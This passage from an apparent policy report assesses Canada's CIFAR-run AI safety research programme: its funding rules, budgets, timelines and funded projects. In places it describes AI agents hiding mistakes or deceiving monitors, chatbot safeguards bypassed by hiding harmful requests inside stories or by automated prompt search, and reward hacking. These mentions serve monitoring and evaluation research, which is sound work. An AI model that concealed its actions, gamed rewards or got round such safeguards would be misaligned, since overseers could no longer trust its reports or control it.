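| Mix of disciplines in the team | 10% |

A proposal from one researcher can outscore an interdisciplinary one because impact counts three and a half times as much as the mix of disciplines. In a hypothetical comparison, a political scientist working alone scores 9 out of 10 for impact, 8 for originality, 9 for excellence, 8 for feasibility and 2 for the mix of disciplines, for a weighted total of 7.9. A political scientist and a computer scientist working together score 7 for impact, 8 each for originality, excellence and feasibility, and 9 for the mix of disciplines, for a total of 7.75. CIFAR has funded at least one project with a single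 named researcher, Michael Inzlicht of the University of Toronto.

Giving impact the most weight suited a programme meant to make AI safer, although reviewers could only guess at a project's impact. They could check an applicant's past work and judge whether a budget was realistic, but they could not know whether a government would adopt a proposed certification scheme in 2028. Applicants who wrote persuasively about policy had an advantage over those who promised less. However, past achievement counted for only 15 per cent, so newcomers to AI safety, whom CIFAR was trying to attract, had a fair chance.

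CIFAR expected to fund up to six projects. It funded eight, for a little over C$1 million, according to *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026). Under the rules, eight projects could receive at most C$1.12 million, so nearly all of them must have received close to the maximum. The announcement does not give the number of applicants, so it is hard to tell whether CIFAR funded more projects than planned because the proposals were strong or because it had money to spare.

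The winners came from a wider group than before. Only two of the eight teams list a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, and only three list anyone from a national AI institute. This is partly because a social scientist or humanities scholar had to lead each team. Still, it shows that CIFAR can reach beyond the institutes on its Council when it writes the eligibility rules to do so.

CIFAR's checks after the award are fairly light. A team reports to CIFAR after the first year and again within 45 days of finishing, summarising its main findings and their effects. It also gives the Council a short online presentation and presents at the programme's annual meeting in autumn 2026. For a two-year project that began at the end of March 2026, the final report would be due in mid-May 2028.

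These duties let CIFAR check whether a team did the work it promised, but they would be less help to the government in judging whether it could use the results. No one has to brief ISED, hand over a working tool or let the NRC repeat an experiment. If Martin is still on the Council, he can hear the presentations and follow up on anything useful, but that depends on his interest and time. The call also does not make the second year's money conditional on a satisfactory first report, although CIFAR may have put such a condition in the individual agreements.

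The programme's one general safeguard is openness. Lowey reported that the co-directors said its results would generally be public and open source, partly so that outsiders could examine them. Other researchers are more likely to notice that a test is badly designed if they can run it themselves. Openness works less well for a test that could help an attacker, and CIFAR has published no general rule for those cases.

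### What C$14,000 of computing can buy

A team in the second call could spend up to 20 per cent of its project costs on access to computing power. At the maximum of C$70,000 a year, that was C$14,000. The team could also buy computer hardware and software, a separate eligible cost with no stated cap.

Whether C$14,000 is enough depends on the question. If a conversation with a commercial chatbot costs 10 cents, the money pays for 140,000 conversations, which is plenty for an experiment on how chatbots change the political views of a few thousand voters. If a researcher instead wants AI agents to work for hours on hard programming tasks, and each attempt costs C$20, the same money pays for 700 attempts. On a test with 100 tasks, she could try one model seven times, or seven models once each. Trying each task only once gives unreliable results, because an agent may fail a task on one attempt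 and complete it on the next.

The cap therefore fits the social science it was written for but would rule out most serious testing of frontier agents. That would be fine if other parts of the programme paid for such testing. The Alignment Project's cloud credits help its four Canadian teams, but the published terms of the other awards include no comparable allowance.

Academics' access to computing power was a worry from the start. In 2025, Papernot said that even Ottawa's C$2 billion commitment to AI computing was "really just keeping us afloat". He proposed research to make checks on AI systems cheaper for people outside the industry. Cryptography, for example, might let a developer prove that a model has a certain property. The developer would then bear most of the cost of testing, and the regulator would only have to verify the proof. The developer would still have to agree to take part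 or be required to by law.

Companies have begun to fill the gap in computing funding. In 2026 Anthropic promised several Canadian institutions C$1 million each in Claude credits, according to BetaKit's *Anthropic commits $10 million to Canadian institutions for AI research*. The recipients include Amii, Mila, the Vector Institute and the University of Toronto. Each gift is worth about 70 times the yearly computing allowance of a second-round Catalyst Project. Anthropic told BetaKit that it would have no control over the research or its findings.

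The credits could influence what researchers study even if nobody interferes. A team with free access to Claude and C$14,000 for everything else will tend to test Claude. If it wants to compare Claude with a model from OpenAI or Google, it has to find the money to use the other model. The public then pays the least towards the comparison, although it is the funder that most wants it.

### How long a decision takes

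| Call | Opened | Closed | Winners announced | Days from closing to announcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catalyst, first | 30 January 2025 | 27 February 2025 | 4 June 2025 | 97 |
| Solution Networks | 4 March 2025 | 15 April 2025 | 19 November 2025 | 218 |
| Alignment Project | By 5 August 2025 | 10 September 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 162 |
| Catalyst, second | 3 October 2025 | 14 November 2025 | 28 March 2026 | 134 |

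The opening date of the first call comes from a report in The Logic the day before it opened. The second Catalyst call took 176 days from opening to announcement, 51 more than the first. CIFAR had expected to decide in January, and projects had to start before 31 March, so the winners may have known well before the public did. The Solution Networks call took longest, partly because it asked only for expressions of interest, after which the best teams normally write full proposals.

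AI changes quickly enough for these delays to matter. Applicants in the second round finished their proposals in November 2025. About ten weeks after CIFAR announced the winners, the federal government gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that no applicant could have named. If a team planned to measure a weakness in one chatbot, the developer could easily replace that chatbot before the team's first interview or experiment.

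There are good reasons to take a few months to award public money. External reviewers need time to spot problems such as a sample that is too small or a question that someone has already answered. Applicants need time to find partners in other fields, as CIFAR wanted them to do. A fixed deadline also lets reviewers compare proposals, while a funder that pays for good ideas as they arrive may have no money left for a better one later.

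Many of the funded questions will also still matter after current models are replaced. One project will interview the same voters several times to study how repeated conversations with a chatbot change their political views, and its design could be reused with next year's chatbot. Work on how to certify AI for use in a profession will also stay relevant as models change. For this kind of research, a better study design justifies starting in March instead of December.

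Slow funding doesn't work for urgent questions. If a new model proved unusually good at finding flaws in hospital software, 134 days would be far too long to wait for a grant decision. CIFAR originally said the programme would include "rapidly deployed projects" as well as longer ones, but its fastest round so far took more than three months after the deadline. CIFAR could set aside a small sum, say C$500,000 a year, for two-page proposals that three reviewers judge within a fortnight. It would have to accept that some of those projects would be poor. Otherwise, urgent questions will have to go to the NRC, whose projects the government can start without a call for proposals.

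### Where the rest of the C$27 million goes

The 12 projects of 2025 cost C$2.4 million, with C$1 million for the first Catalyst Projects and C$1.4 million for the two networks. The Alignment Project adds as much as C$1 million, and the second Catalyst round adds a little over C$1 million. The total is about C$4.4 million, or 16 per cent of C$27 million. CIFAR's own spending is slightly lower, because the IDRC is paying for part of one network and CIFAR has so far announced only C$660,000 of alignment awards.

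ISED pays CIFAR in yearly instalments and planned to pay only C$6 million by the end of March 2026, so CIFAR is not holding more than C$22 million in unspent funds. Awards of C$4.4 million look reasonable for a new programme compared with the planned C$6 million, although some of the award money will be paid out in later years.

CIFAR is still awarding money too slowly to use up the full sum. It announced its C$4.4 million in awards about 14 months after opening the first call, or roughly C$3.8 million a year. At that rate, it would award about C$11 million more by March 2029, for a total of just under C$16 million, leaving about C$11 million for other purposes.

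Some of this probably goes to the national AI institutes. CIFAR's *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) lists Mila's AI Safety Studio and a Vector Institute study of 11 AI models among the projects "awarded in 2025". Neither is one of the 12 projects funded with the C$2.4 million, so the programme seems to fund them from a separate part of its budget. CIFAR has not said how much they receive.

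Amii has built a safety team alongside the programme, with a leader, two research scientists, an engineer and a postdoctoral fellow, according to Lefaivre Škopac (2026) in *Amii Trust & Safety*. She does not name the team's funder. As a rough guess, if each of the three institutes had a team of five at C$150,000 a person, the teams would cost C$2.25 million a year, or C$9 million over four years. That would account for most of the C$11 million left over. CIFAR also has to pay for staff, honoraria, reviews and the annual meeting, which would use up more of it.

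A team that stays together for four years can keep its tools and learn from its mistakes, so it may be a better use of the money than another 90 one-year grants. But the public knows far less about these larger, longer commitments than about the small grants. A social scientist who applies for C$70,000 a year can read how reviewers will score her application, while there are no published criteria for the institutes' share and no published figure for its size.

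### Calls and awards since March 2026

The news headlines on CIFAR's site up to July 2026 show no further safety award after 28 March 2026, but the list may be incomplete and later rounds may have followed.

CIFAR may have opened a new call for Solution Networks. Memorial University's funding tracker has an entry, *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR*, that gives a deadline of 21 April 2026 for up to three networks, with one stream for synthetic content and one for AI safety in the Global South. But the two networks that CIFAR chose in 2025 cover the same subjects, and CIFAR's own page for the networks showed no new call in June 2026, so the university may have reused the previous year's text with a new date. If the call was real and took as long as the last one, its winners would have been due around the end of November.

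In June 2026 the government promised C$50 million to expand CAISI, some of which may reach CIFAR. In September it committed C$150 million to LawZero, outside the CIFAR programme, and Germany committed €100 million, as Yoon reported in *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?* (2026). Fifteen months earlier LawZero's founder, Bengio, had won C$100,000 in the first Catalyst round for a project with much the same aim, work towards a system that monitors AI agents. Canada's commitment to LawZero is more than 30 times the value of all 24 CIFAR projects together. Officials presumably examined LawZero's plans before committing that much, but the government has not published an assessment of them to compare with CIFAR's scoring table.

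## What the funded projects and the national AI institutes have produced

Of the 24 safety projects CIFAR had announced by March 2026, nine are about keeping AI systems aligned with people's intentions and under human control. Eight deal with misinformation, synthetic content and manipulation, and receive more money than those nine. Only the ten one-year projects from 2025 were due to finish by December 2026. Engineers at the Vector Institute and professors who hold Canada CIFAR AI Chairs produced the most widely used Canadian work on testing AI models, outside these grants.

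### What the 24 projects are about

The table sorts the projects by the main risk each one addresses. The funding column is based on the assumptions that every second-round Catalyst Project received the maximum and that each Alignment Project award lasts one year.

| Main subject | Catalyst 2025 | Networks 2025 | Alignment 2026 | Catalyst 2026 | All projects | Funding (C$ thousand) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
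| Alignment and human control | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 1,135 |
| Misinformation, synthetic content and manipulation | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 1,560 |
| Evaluation methods | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 365 |
| Bias and language | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 840 |
| Governance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 280 |
| Total | 10 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 4,180 |

Some of these placements are debatable. The alignment group includes a safety system for automated chemistry laboratories, a study of how programmers keep control of AI coding tools, and a physicist's work on how models learn from data. Without those three, the group would shrink to six. Mijung Park's project on stopping image generators from producing sexual content or reproducing private data could be in a privacy group of its own.

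Misinformation and bias receive 57 per cent of the money, compared with 27 per cent for alignment and control. This is mostly because both C$700,000 networks work on present harms. Among the smaller grants, alignment receives more than misinformation.

No project is mainly about biological weapons or about attackers using AI to break into computers. The second gap may exist because the government gave cybersecurity to the NRC. *Major report warns that rapid AI advances are upping the tech's risks* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that in January 2025 the programme planned to support networks on problems such as how developers, users and regulators could tell each other about weaknesses in AI systems. CIFAR's first two networks instead addressed court evidence and Nigerian Pidgin. A network on sharing information about weaknesses would have been more directly useful to a government trying to judge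 AI for itself, but because the programme is investigator-led, it can fund one only if someone proposes it.

### Present harms or the gravest risks

Papernot and Régis, the programme's co-directors, chose to begin with known and emerging risks partly because they saw safety as necessary for wider use of AI. Lowey reported Régis's argument that people will not adopt AI they think is unsafe, and that unanticipated problems would set adoption back. This argument suited the political climate in June 2025, when CIFAR announced its first ten projects. Governments were turning from safety to adoption, and Ottawa planned to put AI's economic potential first at its upcoming G7 summit (Karadeglija (2025), in *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*, describes the shift).

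The co-directors also had specific Canadian problems in mind. Régis cited the final report of the public inquiry into foreign interference, which mentioned that AI could increase disinformation. Papernot worried about health records, because existing privacy techniques do not protect them well enough from general-purpose AI. Researchers can already measure harms like these with accessible data and users.

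The evidence on catastrophic risks was less settled. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which guided the co-directors' choice of topics, found that experts disagreed about AI's dangers and about how new advances would unfold. A month earlier, a literature review by Cohere's research arm had concluded that language models posed no immediate biological risk. Each project received C$100,000, so it was reasonable to favour questions a small team could answer in a year.

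Matthew da Mota argued for the opposite order a month after CAISI's launch. In *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch* (2024), he wanted the institute to focus mainly on the most severe global risks, such as loss of control over advanced AI or its misuse, because countries can only deal with those together. A country can do a good deal about disinformation at home, but it cannot protect itself alone from a dangerous system built abroad. He thought this focus would protect Canadians and secure Canada a central place in international talks.

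His argument has since become stronger. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that by September 2026 several researchers from large AI developers had warned that the technology could kill everyone, perhaps within ten years. These researchers have seen systems that most academics have not, though their warnings are not proof.

Ottawa has since shifted its funding toward the research da Mota favoured, though mostly outside CIFAR. The C$150 million for LawZero is for work on AI agents that might deceive people or resist control. Counting that commitment, nearly all of Canada's spending on outside safety research goes to loss of control. There is therefore less reason than in 2024 to shift CIFAR's small grants to loss of control too, but still as much reason to fund work on deliberate misuse.

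Da Mota also wanted governance research on who should decide whether a company may develop a system with dangerous capabilities, and on how governments could respond together to an emergency. CIFAR's second Catalyst round brought in the social scientists he had hoped for, but its two governance projects address different questions. One, led by Victoria Lemieux at the University of British Columbia, treats AI safety as a shared resource that a community manages together, like a fishery. It draws on the Haudenosaunee Great Law of Peace and will test its model with Indigenous communities. The other studies how to certify AI for professional roles in fields such as health care and finance.

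### Monitoring AI agents

Yoshua Bengio's Catalyst Project is about why a language model does what it does. A model can give a plausible explanation for an action that had another cause, so asking it for its reasons is a poor safeguard. Brooks describes a plan to train AI to propose hidden reasons behind an output, to evaluate the accuracy of those reasons, and eventually to use the method in a monitor for AI agents.

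The method relies on generative flow networks, a type of model that Bengio helped to develop. These networks learn to produce many different answers, each roughly in proportion to its score, whereas ordinary training for a high score tends to make a model settle on the single best-scoring answer.

Suppose an AI agent deletes a log file, and there are three possible explanations: it was freeing up disk space (score 6), following an instruction (score 3) or hiding a mistake (score 1). A model that always picks the best explanation would report the disk space every time. A flow network would propose the hidden mistake about one time in ten. That 10 per cent chance of concealment could be enough for a monitor to block the action and call a person. But the scores are hard to get right, and a monitor with bad scores would either miss deception or interrupt the agent constantly.

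Bengio founded LawZero in the same month that CIFAR announced this grant. LawZero grew out of Mila, and many of its researchers have ties to Mila. CIFAR has not named any government body that uses results from the grant.

Sheila McIlraith's project addresses the same problem but starts with the rules an agent should follow. She proposed to turn instructions written for people, such as a staff training manual, into formal rules that people can still read. A manual might require a manager's approval for any refund above C$500. A program could monitor the agent's actions and stop it if it tried to pay such a refund before the approval arrived. Unlike a test before release, this check would run while the agent is working.

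*Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) probably came from this project, since its subject is close to McIlraith's. The paper's acknowledgements list a CAISI Catalyst Grant and money from the Communications Security Establishment, provided through a joint grant with the federal science funder NSERC for a project on safe and secure AI systems.

This funding is one of the few visible links between CIFAR's safety grants and a federal agency that might have a practical use for the results. It doesn't show that the agency uses the research, and the acknowledgements state that researchers on these grants do not represent the agency. The acknowledgements also list the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, the province of Ontario, the Vector Institute's corporate sponsors and a company's gift of computing, so it is impossible to tell how much of the paper is due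 to CAISI.

### How to measure a one-in-a-million failure

Bei Jiang, a statistician at the University of Alberta, is studying AI failures so rare that ordinary testing would almost certainly miss them. These failures matter because popular chatbots have so many conversations. A chatbot that gave out dangerous instructions once in every million conversations would do so about 100 times a day if it had 100 million conversations a day.

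To see how hard such a failure is to find, suppose that each test conversation has a probability *p* of one in a million of failing, independently of the others. The chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* tests is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Tests | Chance of seeing at least one failure |
| --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 3 million | 95% |
| 4.6 million | 99% |

A tester therefore needs about three million conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once. At 10 cents each, those conversations would cost C$300,000, nearly twice Jiang's C$165,000 award. Measuring the rate to within about 10 per cent would take around 100 failures, which would require 100 million conversations and cost C$10 million.

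The same calculation shows that a clean test result can be weak evidence of safety. If a tester runs 10,000 conversations and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (at 95 per cent confidence), which is 300 times one in a million. Two models could therefore both pass the test even if one fails hundreds of times more often than the other.

According to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026), Jiang proposes to use standard statistical tools for rare events, which people who evaluate language models have mostly neglected. The announcement does not specify which tools. A common one is to test dangerous cases far more often than they occur in real life and then adjust the results for the difference.

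Suppose that nearly all failures happen when a user hides a harmful request inside a story, and that one real conversation in 10,000 is of this kind. The tester runs 10,000 such conversations and sees 100 failures, a rate of 1 in 100. She multiplies that by 1 in 10,000 to get an overall failure rate of one in a million. This estimate is about as precise as one from 100 million ordinary conversations, but it costs C$1,000 instead of C$10 million.

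The shortcut depends on her knowing where the failures are. If the model also failed when users wrote in a rare language, and she never tested that language, her estimate would be too low. Attackers cause a different problem, because they don't pick prompts at random. Once somebody finds a prompt that works, thousands of people can copy it, so a one-in-a-million failure can quickly become common.

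In his Catalyst Project at Mila, Gauthier Gidel is building an automatic method to find prompts that break a model's safeguards. It borrows from attacks on image recognition, which change an image slightly in whatever direction most increases the model's error. Text is harder to attack this way because a word cannot change by a tiny amount. Gidel's method could find a weakness, and Jiang's could then estimate how often ordinary users would run into it.

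Developers usually try to correct a fault in a model by training it further, but this may suppress the behaviour only in the situations that testers check. Linglong Kong, also in Alberta, wants to establish statistically when such corrections can be trusted and when a model needs stronger safeguards.

All three projects would be useful to a government evaluator, even one with no special access to a developer. Jiang's would be especially useful for setting a standard, because a regulator could not enforce a maximum failure rate without a practical way to measure it.

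### CIPHER and foreign disinformation

CIPHER, which looks for foreign disinformation aimed at Canadians, has the most visible practical results of the funded projects. Matthew Taylor, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and Amii, and Brian McQuinn, who studies conflict at the University of Regina, lead it. The software scans foreign media sites for doubtful claims and passes them to a human fact-checker. In February 2026 it covered only Russian campaigns, but the team expected to add Chinese ones and perhaps material from the United States, according to Calgary Journal's *Canadian researchers develop AI tool to fight online disinformation* (2026).

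The Kyiv Independent reported that CIPHER found persistent Russian efforts to weaken Canadian support for Ukraine. A government could act on that finding, which came from a grant of C$100,000. But Russian campaigns on this subject were already well known, and McQuinn had worked on a 2023 report about them with Marcus Kolga, a Canadian specialist in Russian disinformation. CIPHER's main contribution is speed, since it lets a small team follow more material than its members could read.

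The software needs a human fact-checker because most of the articles it flags could be innocent. Suppose it reads 10,000 articles, of which 100 belong to a foreign campaign. If it catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, it will flag 90 campaign articles and 495 innocent ones, so about 85 per cent of its flags will be false. A government or newspaper that published the flags without checking them would wrongly accuse many people of spreading Russian propaganda. These figures are invented, and any buyer should ask for the software's actual error rates.

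CIFAR expected civil society groups to use the tool. In October 2025, four months after CIFAR announced the grant, McQuinn and Taylor founded a company, Cipher, with Cody Buntain of the University of Maryland. In May 2026, Cipher published its first report, written with the monitoring group DisinfoWatch, on foreign interest in the Alberta separatist movement. McQuinn said in BetaKit's *Meet the AI company tracking the foreign actors stoking Alberta separatism* that a research centre cannot do some things and that a company can move faster.

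He may well be right. A disinformation campaign can start and finish before CIFAR awards a grant, and a company with paying customers can keep the tool running after the grant ends. But the move makes it harder to keep the co-directors' promise that results would generally be public and open source. A company has a reason to keep its best methods secret, and people running disinformation campaigns could avoid detection more easily if they could read the code. If federal officials want to use CIPHER, they may have to buy access to a tool that federal money helped develop.

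### Courts and Nigerian Pidgin

The Solution Network on courts deals with fake evidence and with legal documents that contain material made up by AI. Almost anyone can now forge a convincing video, which used to take time and money. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto and Maura Grossman of the University of Waterloo lead a team of six academics who plan to build a free, open-source tool for judges, court staff and people without lawyers. Many of these users cannot afford to hire an expert to examine a video.

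The team wants the tool to show users when a result is uncertain, which is probably its most important feature. Brooks reported that the team would count it as real progress if the tool got 50 to 70 per cent of the way to ruling out synthetic content. Such a tool could help a court decide which videos an expert should examine. But it would be dangerous for a judge to treat its output as conclusive because, as Grossman pointed out, somebody's freedom may depend on whether a video is real.

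Fake citations in court documents are easier to detect than fake videos. If a lawyer cites a case that a chatbot invented, software can search a legal database and report that the case isn't there. No such database exists for videos, and a detector trained on this year's fakes may fail on next year's. The network's funding runs until late 2027, and after that someone will have to update the detector or it will soon be useless.

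The second network works on Nigerian Pidgin, which more than 140 million people speak, mainly in West Africa. Language models trained on standard English often misclassify harmless Pidgin as abuse, so a social media company that uses such a model to moderate posts may delete harmless ones. Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari of York University and Blessing Ogbuokiri of Brock University plan to build the first benchmarks for bias and safety in Pidgin. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing models.

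A simple version of such a test would give a model 1,000 harmless sentences in standard English and the same sentences in Pidgin. If the model labelled 20 of the English sentences and 120 of the Pidgin ones as abusive, it would be six times as likely to wrongly flag a sentence in Pidgin. The translations have to sound natural, or the test would measure translation errors. A group of citizens in Nigeria will therefore help to check the data and the models, and three of the six team members work at Nigerian universities.

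The Pidgin network is less obviously connected to Canadian state capacity than the others. Its results will be most useful to African policymakers and to companies. Ogbuokiri expects the work could also help immigrant and Indigenous communities in Canada who speak other varieties of English. That would matter to a federal department planning to add a chatbot to a public service, if someone built equivalent tests for those varieties.

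### Experiments on persuasion

Four of the eight projects from March 2026 study how AI changes what people believe or whom they trust. Semra Sevi and Can Mekik at the University of Toronto will compare voters who talk to a chatbot once with voters who talk to it repeatedly. They want to separate the effect of familiarity from the effect of personalised messages. Seth Wynes and Sam Johnson at the University of Waterloo will test whether a safeguard can detect and neutralise biased information while people are still discussing a public question. According to Davidson, they hope to give guidance for public consultations, which would make government a likely user.

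Jean-François Godbout of the Université de Montréal leads a bilingual study of how well AI can correct false beliefs. Its findings will feed into Veracity, an open-source fact-checking tool. The ability that makes a chatbot good at correcting false beliefs could also make it good at planting them, so the four projects should be more valuable together than separately.

For his project, Michael Inzlicht is studying whether a chatbot that sounds caring makes patients worse at judging medical advice. He will use signal detection theory, which measures how trusting people are separately from how well they tell good advice from bad. Suppose a patient sees 50 good recommendations and 50 bad ones. She accepts 40 of the good ones and 10 of the bad from a neutral chatbot, but 45 of the good ones and 25 of the bad from a caring one. The caring chatbot has made her more trusting and less able to spot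 bad advice, but a researcher who counted only the good advice she accepted would call it an improvement.

### The Vector Institute's test of 11 models

The Vector Institute's *State of Evaluation Study*, published in April 2025, tested 11 leading models on 16 benchmarks. Five models, from Alibaba, Meta, Cohere, Mistral and DeepSeek, had openly available weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone could download and run them. The other six were closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The benchmarks included both short questions, which a model answers once, and longer tasks that require a series of steps with tools such as a web browser.

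The main findings were:

- Closed models generally did better than open ones, especially on complex tasks, although DeepSeek's R1 was competitive on most benchmarks.
- OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the strongest on tasks with several steps, but every model had trouble with open-ended planning.
- The same two models refused harmful requests more often than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did.
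- Most models did much worse on questions about images when they had to write an answer instead of choosing from a list. The drop was smallest for o1.

Developers have since replaced all 11 models with far more capable ones, so these results don't show what AI can do now. The methods remain more useful than the results. Vector published its code, its questions and the models' answers, and its *Evaluation Leaderboard* shows individual responses as well as scores. Publishing these details matters because small choices in how to run a test can change the result a lot. John Willes, who led the project, said in Hemmadi's *This new test shows the pros and cons of major AI models* (2025) that three evaluators could get three different results from the same benchmarks.

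Openness also helps with a possible conflict of interest. Vector tested a model made by Cohere, one of its sponsors. Nothing suggests that the sponsorship affected the results, and anyone who suspects it did can rerun the tests. A government laboratory would not be sponsored by the companies it tests, but it could have a similar conflict with Cohere, because the federal government has invested in the company.

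A team of five engineers began the study in the summer of 2024, months before CAISI existed, and started testing models around December. The CIFAR programme can therefore have funded at most the later part. Vector also receives money from Ontario, from the federal government through CIFAR and from its corporate sponsors.

If all five engineers worked on the study full time for nine months at C$150,000 a year each, staff time alone cost about C$560,000, more than a C$100,000 Catalyst Grant could have covered.

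Vector worked with the UK AI Security Institute and the organisation Arcadia Impact to build the institute's *Inspect Evals*, a public collection of tests for AI models. One test checks whether outsiders can trick an AI agent into leaking data, and another checks whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure to lie. The collection is the clearest example of why keeping a team is useful, because someone has to keep adding tests and repair old ones when the software changes. Vector also worked with Google DeepMind to publish and independently check that company's tests for dangerous capabilities.

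A British government body has a documented use for Vector's work on evaluation, but CAISI's use of it is less clear. In April 2025 Hemmadi reported that Vector was working with CAISI and that Deval Pandya, who runs Vector's AI engineering, was in a group that advised federal officials on AI risks. This contact is useful, but it gives officials advice more than the ability to do evaluations themselves. Pandya also acknowledged that Vector could not continuously test every new model, and he hoped other organisations would take on some of the work.

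### Mila's studio and Amii's team

Mila's AI Safety Studio aims to develop safeguards for vulnerable users of companion chatbots, which people use as friends, partners or confidants. Testing these products with single questions can miss harm that develops over weeks of conversation, such as a lonely user growing dependent on the chatbot. A chatbot may also respond properly to a first mention of self-harm but less carefully after the user has described the same feelings for a month. Developers can also change a companion's behaviour suddenly with an update.

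A permanent team could keep a set of long, realistic conversations and run them again after each update, while a one-year project could describe the problem only once. The results could help Parliament as it considers the duties for chatbot companies in Bill C-34. The CIFAR programme probably pays for at least part of the studio, but Davidson does not say how many staff there are.

Amii's safety team has five people. Its research agenda builds on the institute's strength in reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. This matters for safety because a system may learn to collect the reward without doing what its designers wanted. The team plans to study weaknesses in frontier models and to design and test new safeguards.

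Lefaivre Škopac, who directs the team, described 2025 as a year for building foundations and 2026 as the year for doing the research. Hiring people and agreeing on the work took about a year, as long as an entire first-round Catalyst Project. This is a strong argument against asking a new team for results within 12 months.

| Institute | Safety work | Known staff | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
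| Vector | Tests of 11 models, shared test collection | Five engineers on the study | Vector, with federal, Ontario and corporate money; CIFAR programme's share unclear |
| Mila | Safeguards for companion chatbots | Not disclosed | Probably the CIFAR programme, at least in part |
| Amii | Weaknesses and safeguards in frontier models | Five, including one engineer | Not disclosed; works with the CIFAR programme |

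Vector's engineers and Amii's team total ten people. With a studio of similar size at Mila, the standing safety teams at the three institutes would have around 15 people, none of them government employees, though other staff surely help.

### The Chairs as a source of talent

Most of the senior scientists in CIFAR's safety projects were already part of another federal programme, the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs. Seventeen of the 24 teams included a Chair when CIFAR announced their awards. These teams had 17 different Chairs among them, about 12 per cent of the 143 the government was supporting in May 2026, according to CIFAR (2026). The safety programme has therefore mostly given established researchers a reason to spend some of their time on safety.

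This is quick and cheap because a Chair already has a university post, students and a laboratory, and the government does not have to persuade anyone to move to Ottawa. The programme helps institutes and universities pay for professors and their labs (Hemmadi, 2026, *Canada’s AI research program names final batch of professors*). The C$24 million for 42 new and renewed Chairs averages about C$570,000 each, far more than any Catalyst Grant.

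Two Chairs at the University of Waterloo have arguably done more for AI testing than any of the 24 projects so far. Wenhu Chen developed MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and Victor Zhong developed OSWorld, which tests whether a model can use a computer as a person would. *Building safer AI with advanced evaluation methods* (Brooks, 2025) reports that major developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, use their benchmarks. CIFAR does not attribute either benchmark to CAISI funding.

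Chen's MMLU-Pro improves on earlier tests of its kind partly by giving a model ten possible answers to each question instead of four. A model that can answer 60 per cent of the questions and picks at random on the rest would score about 70 per cent with four choices but 64 per cent with ten, which is closer to its actual ability. Zhong's test gives a model a working computer and a task, such as creating a document, and checks what the model does. He also built a version in which people keep submitting new tasks, so that developers cannot simply train their models on the old ones.

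These tests mainly measure ability, and a capable model is not necessarily safe. But to find out whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, a government first has to know whether the model can operate a computer.

In May 2026 the government added more Chairs, including Serena Wang, who works on the AI certification project, and Mathias Lécuyer, a member of CIFAR's safety Research Council. McGill University's *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* describes six more appointments, which would bring the total to 149 if nobody has left. One of the six is AJung Moon, who develops ways to test the safety of a whole robot before anyone uses it. Aviation and car manufacturing have long had such methods, but most of robotics still lacks them.

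Canada has to compete for these people. In July 2025, CIFAR and the three national AI institutes asked the federal government in a joint letter for more help in a "global war for AI talent", BetaKit reported. Gillian Hadfield had won one of the first Catalyst Grants for research on teaching AI agents to reason about social norms. At the time of the letter, she was on leave from the University of Toronto and at Johns Hopkins University in the United States.

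## Government-directed projects and joint testing with other countries

CAISI has started at least 13 projects at the NRC and taken part in two international testing exercises. In those exercises, Canadian researchers translated test questions and judged the answers, while other countries ran the main tests. In June 2026, 19 months after CAISI's launch, the NRC was still looking for someone to set up an AI safety laboratory.

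### The 13 projects at the NRC

In a briefing note from late 2025, ISED counted 13 government-directed projects, on subjects such as deepfake detection, safe robotic automation, the risks of autonomous AI agents, and benchmarks and evaluations for AI models. It did not name the projects or their leaders, and there seems to be no public list, so the projects, like the NRC's share of the money, are hard to trace.

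The projects may be small. If the NRC received half of the C$23 million that does not go to CIFAR, it would have C$2.3 million a year, or about C$177,000 for each of 13 projects. That is less than the cost of one specialist at C$200,000 a year. In that case, either several projects share the same few people or the NRC adds its own money. The two international exercises probably count towards the 13, since the Canadian AI Safety Institute includes joint testing among its government-directed projects.

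The reports on those exercises are also the best evidence of the team's size. They list the contributors without their countries, but the names seem to be grouped by country and alphabetized within each group. The group that appears to be Canadian has four people in the report on languages and nine in the later report on AI agents. Three people are in both, for a total of ten researchers. How much of their time they spent on the work is unknown.

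The National Research Council of Canada (NRC) has its own computing cluster, Beatrix, which supports AI research in universities, companies and government, according to its *Digital Technologies Research Centre* page. The page also lists a programme that helps intelligence and security agencies analyse their data. It is unclear whether CAISI's projects use the cluster or any secure facility.

### The planned laboratory

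*AI Safety Lab Lead (RCO)*, a National Research Council of Canada job advertisement that closed on 8 June 2026, sought someone to "establish and lead" an AI safety laboratory with money from CAISI. This is presumably the laboratory that ISED mentioned in its 2026–27 plan. The lead will hire a team, build systems to test frontier models at scale, write procedures that others can repeat, create new benchmarks and turn the results into advice for officials. The post is permanent and pays about C$120,000 to C$168,000 a year.

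A permanent post is a firmer commitment than a statement in a departmental plan. The NRC also wanted someone who knew Inspect and Moonshot, free testing tools from the British and Singaporean institutes. With these tools, a new laboratory can start with tests that other governments have already tried and compare its results with theirs more easily.

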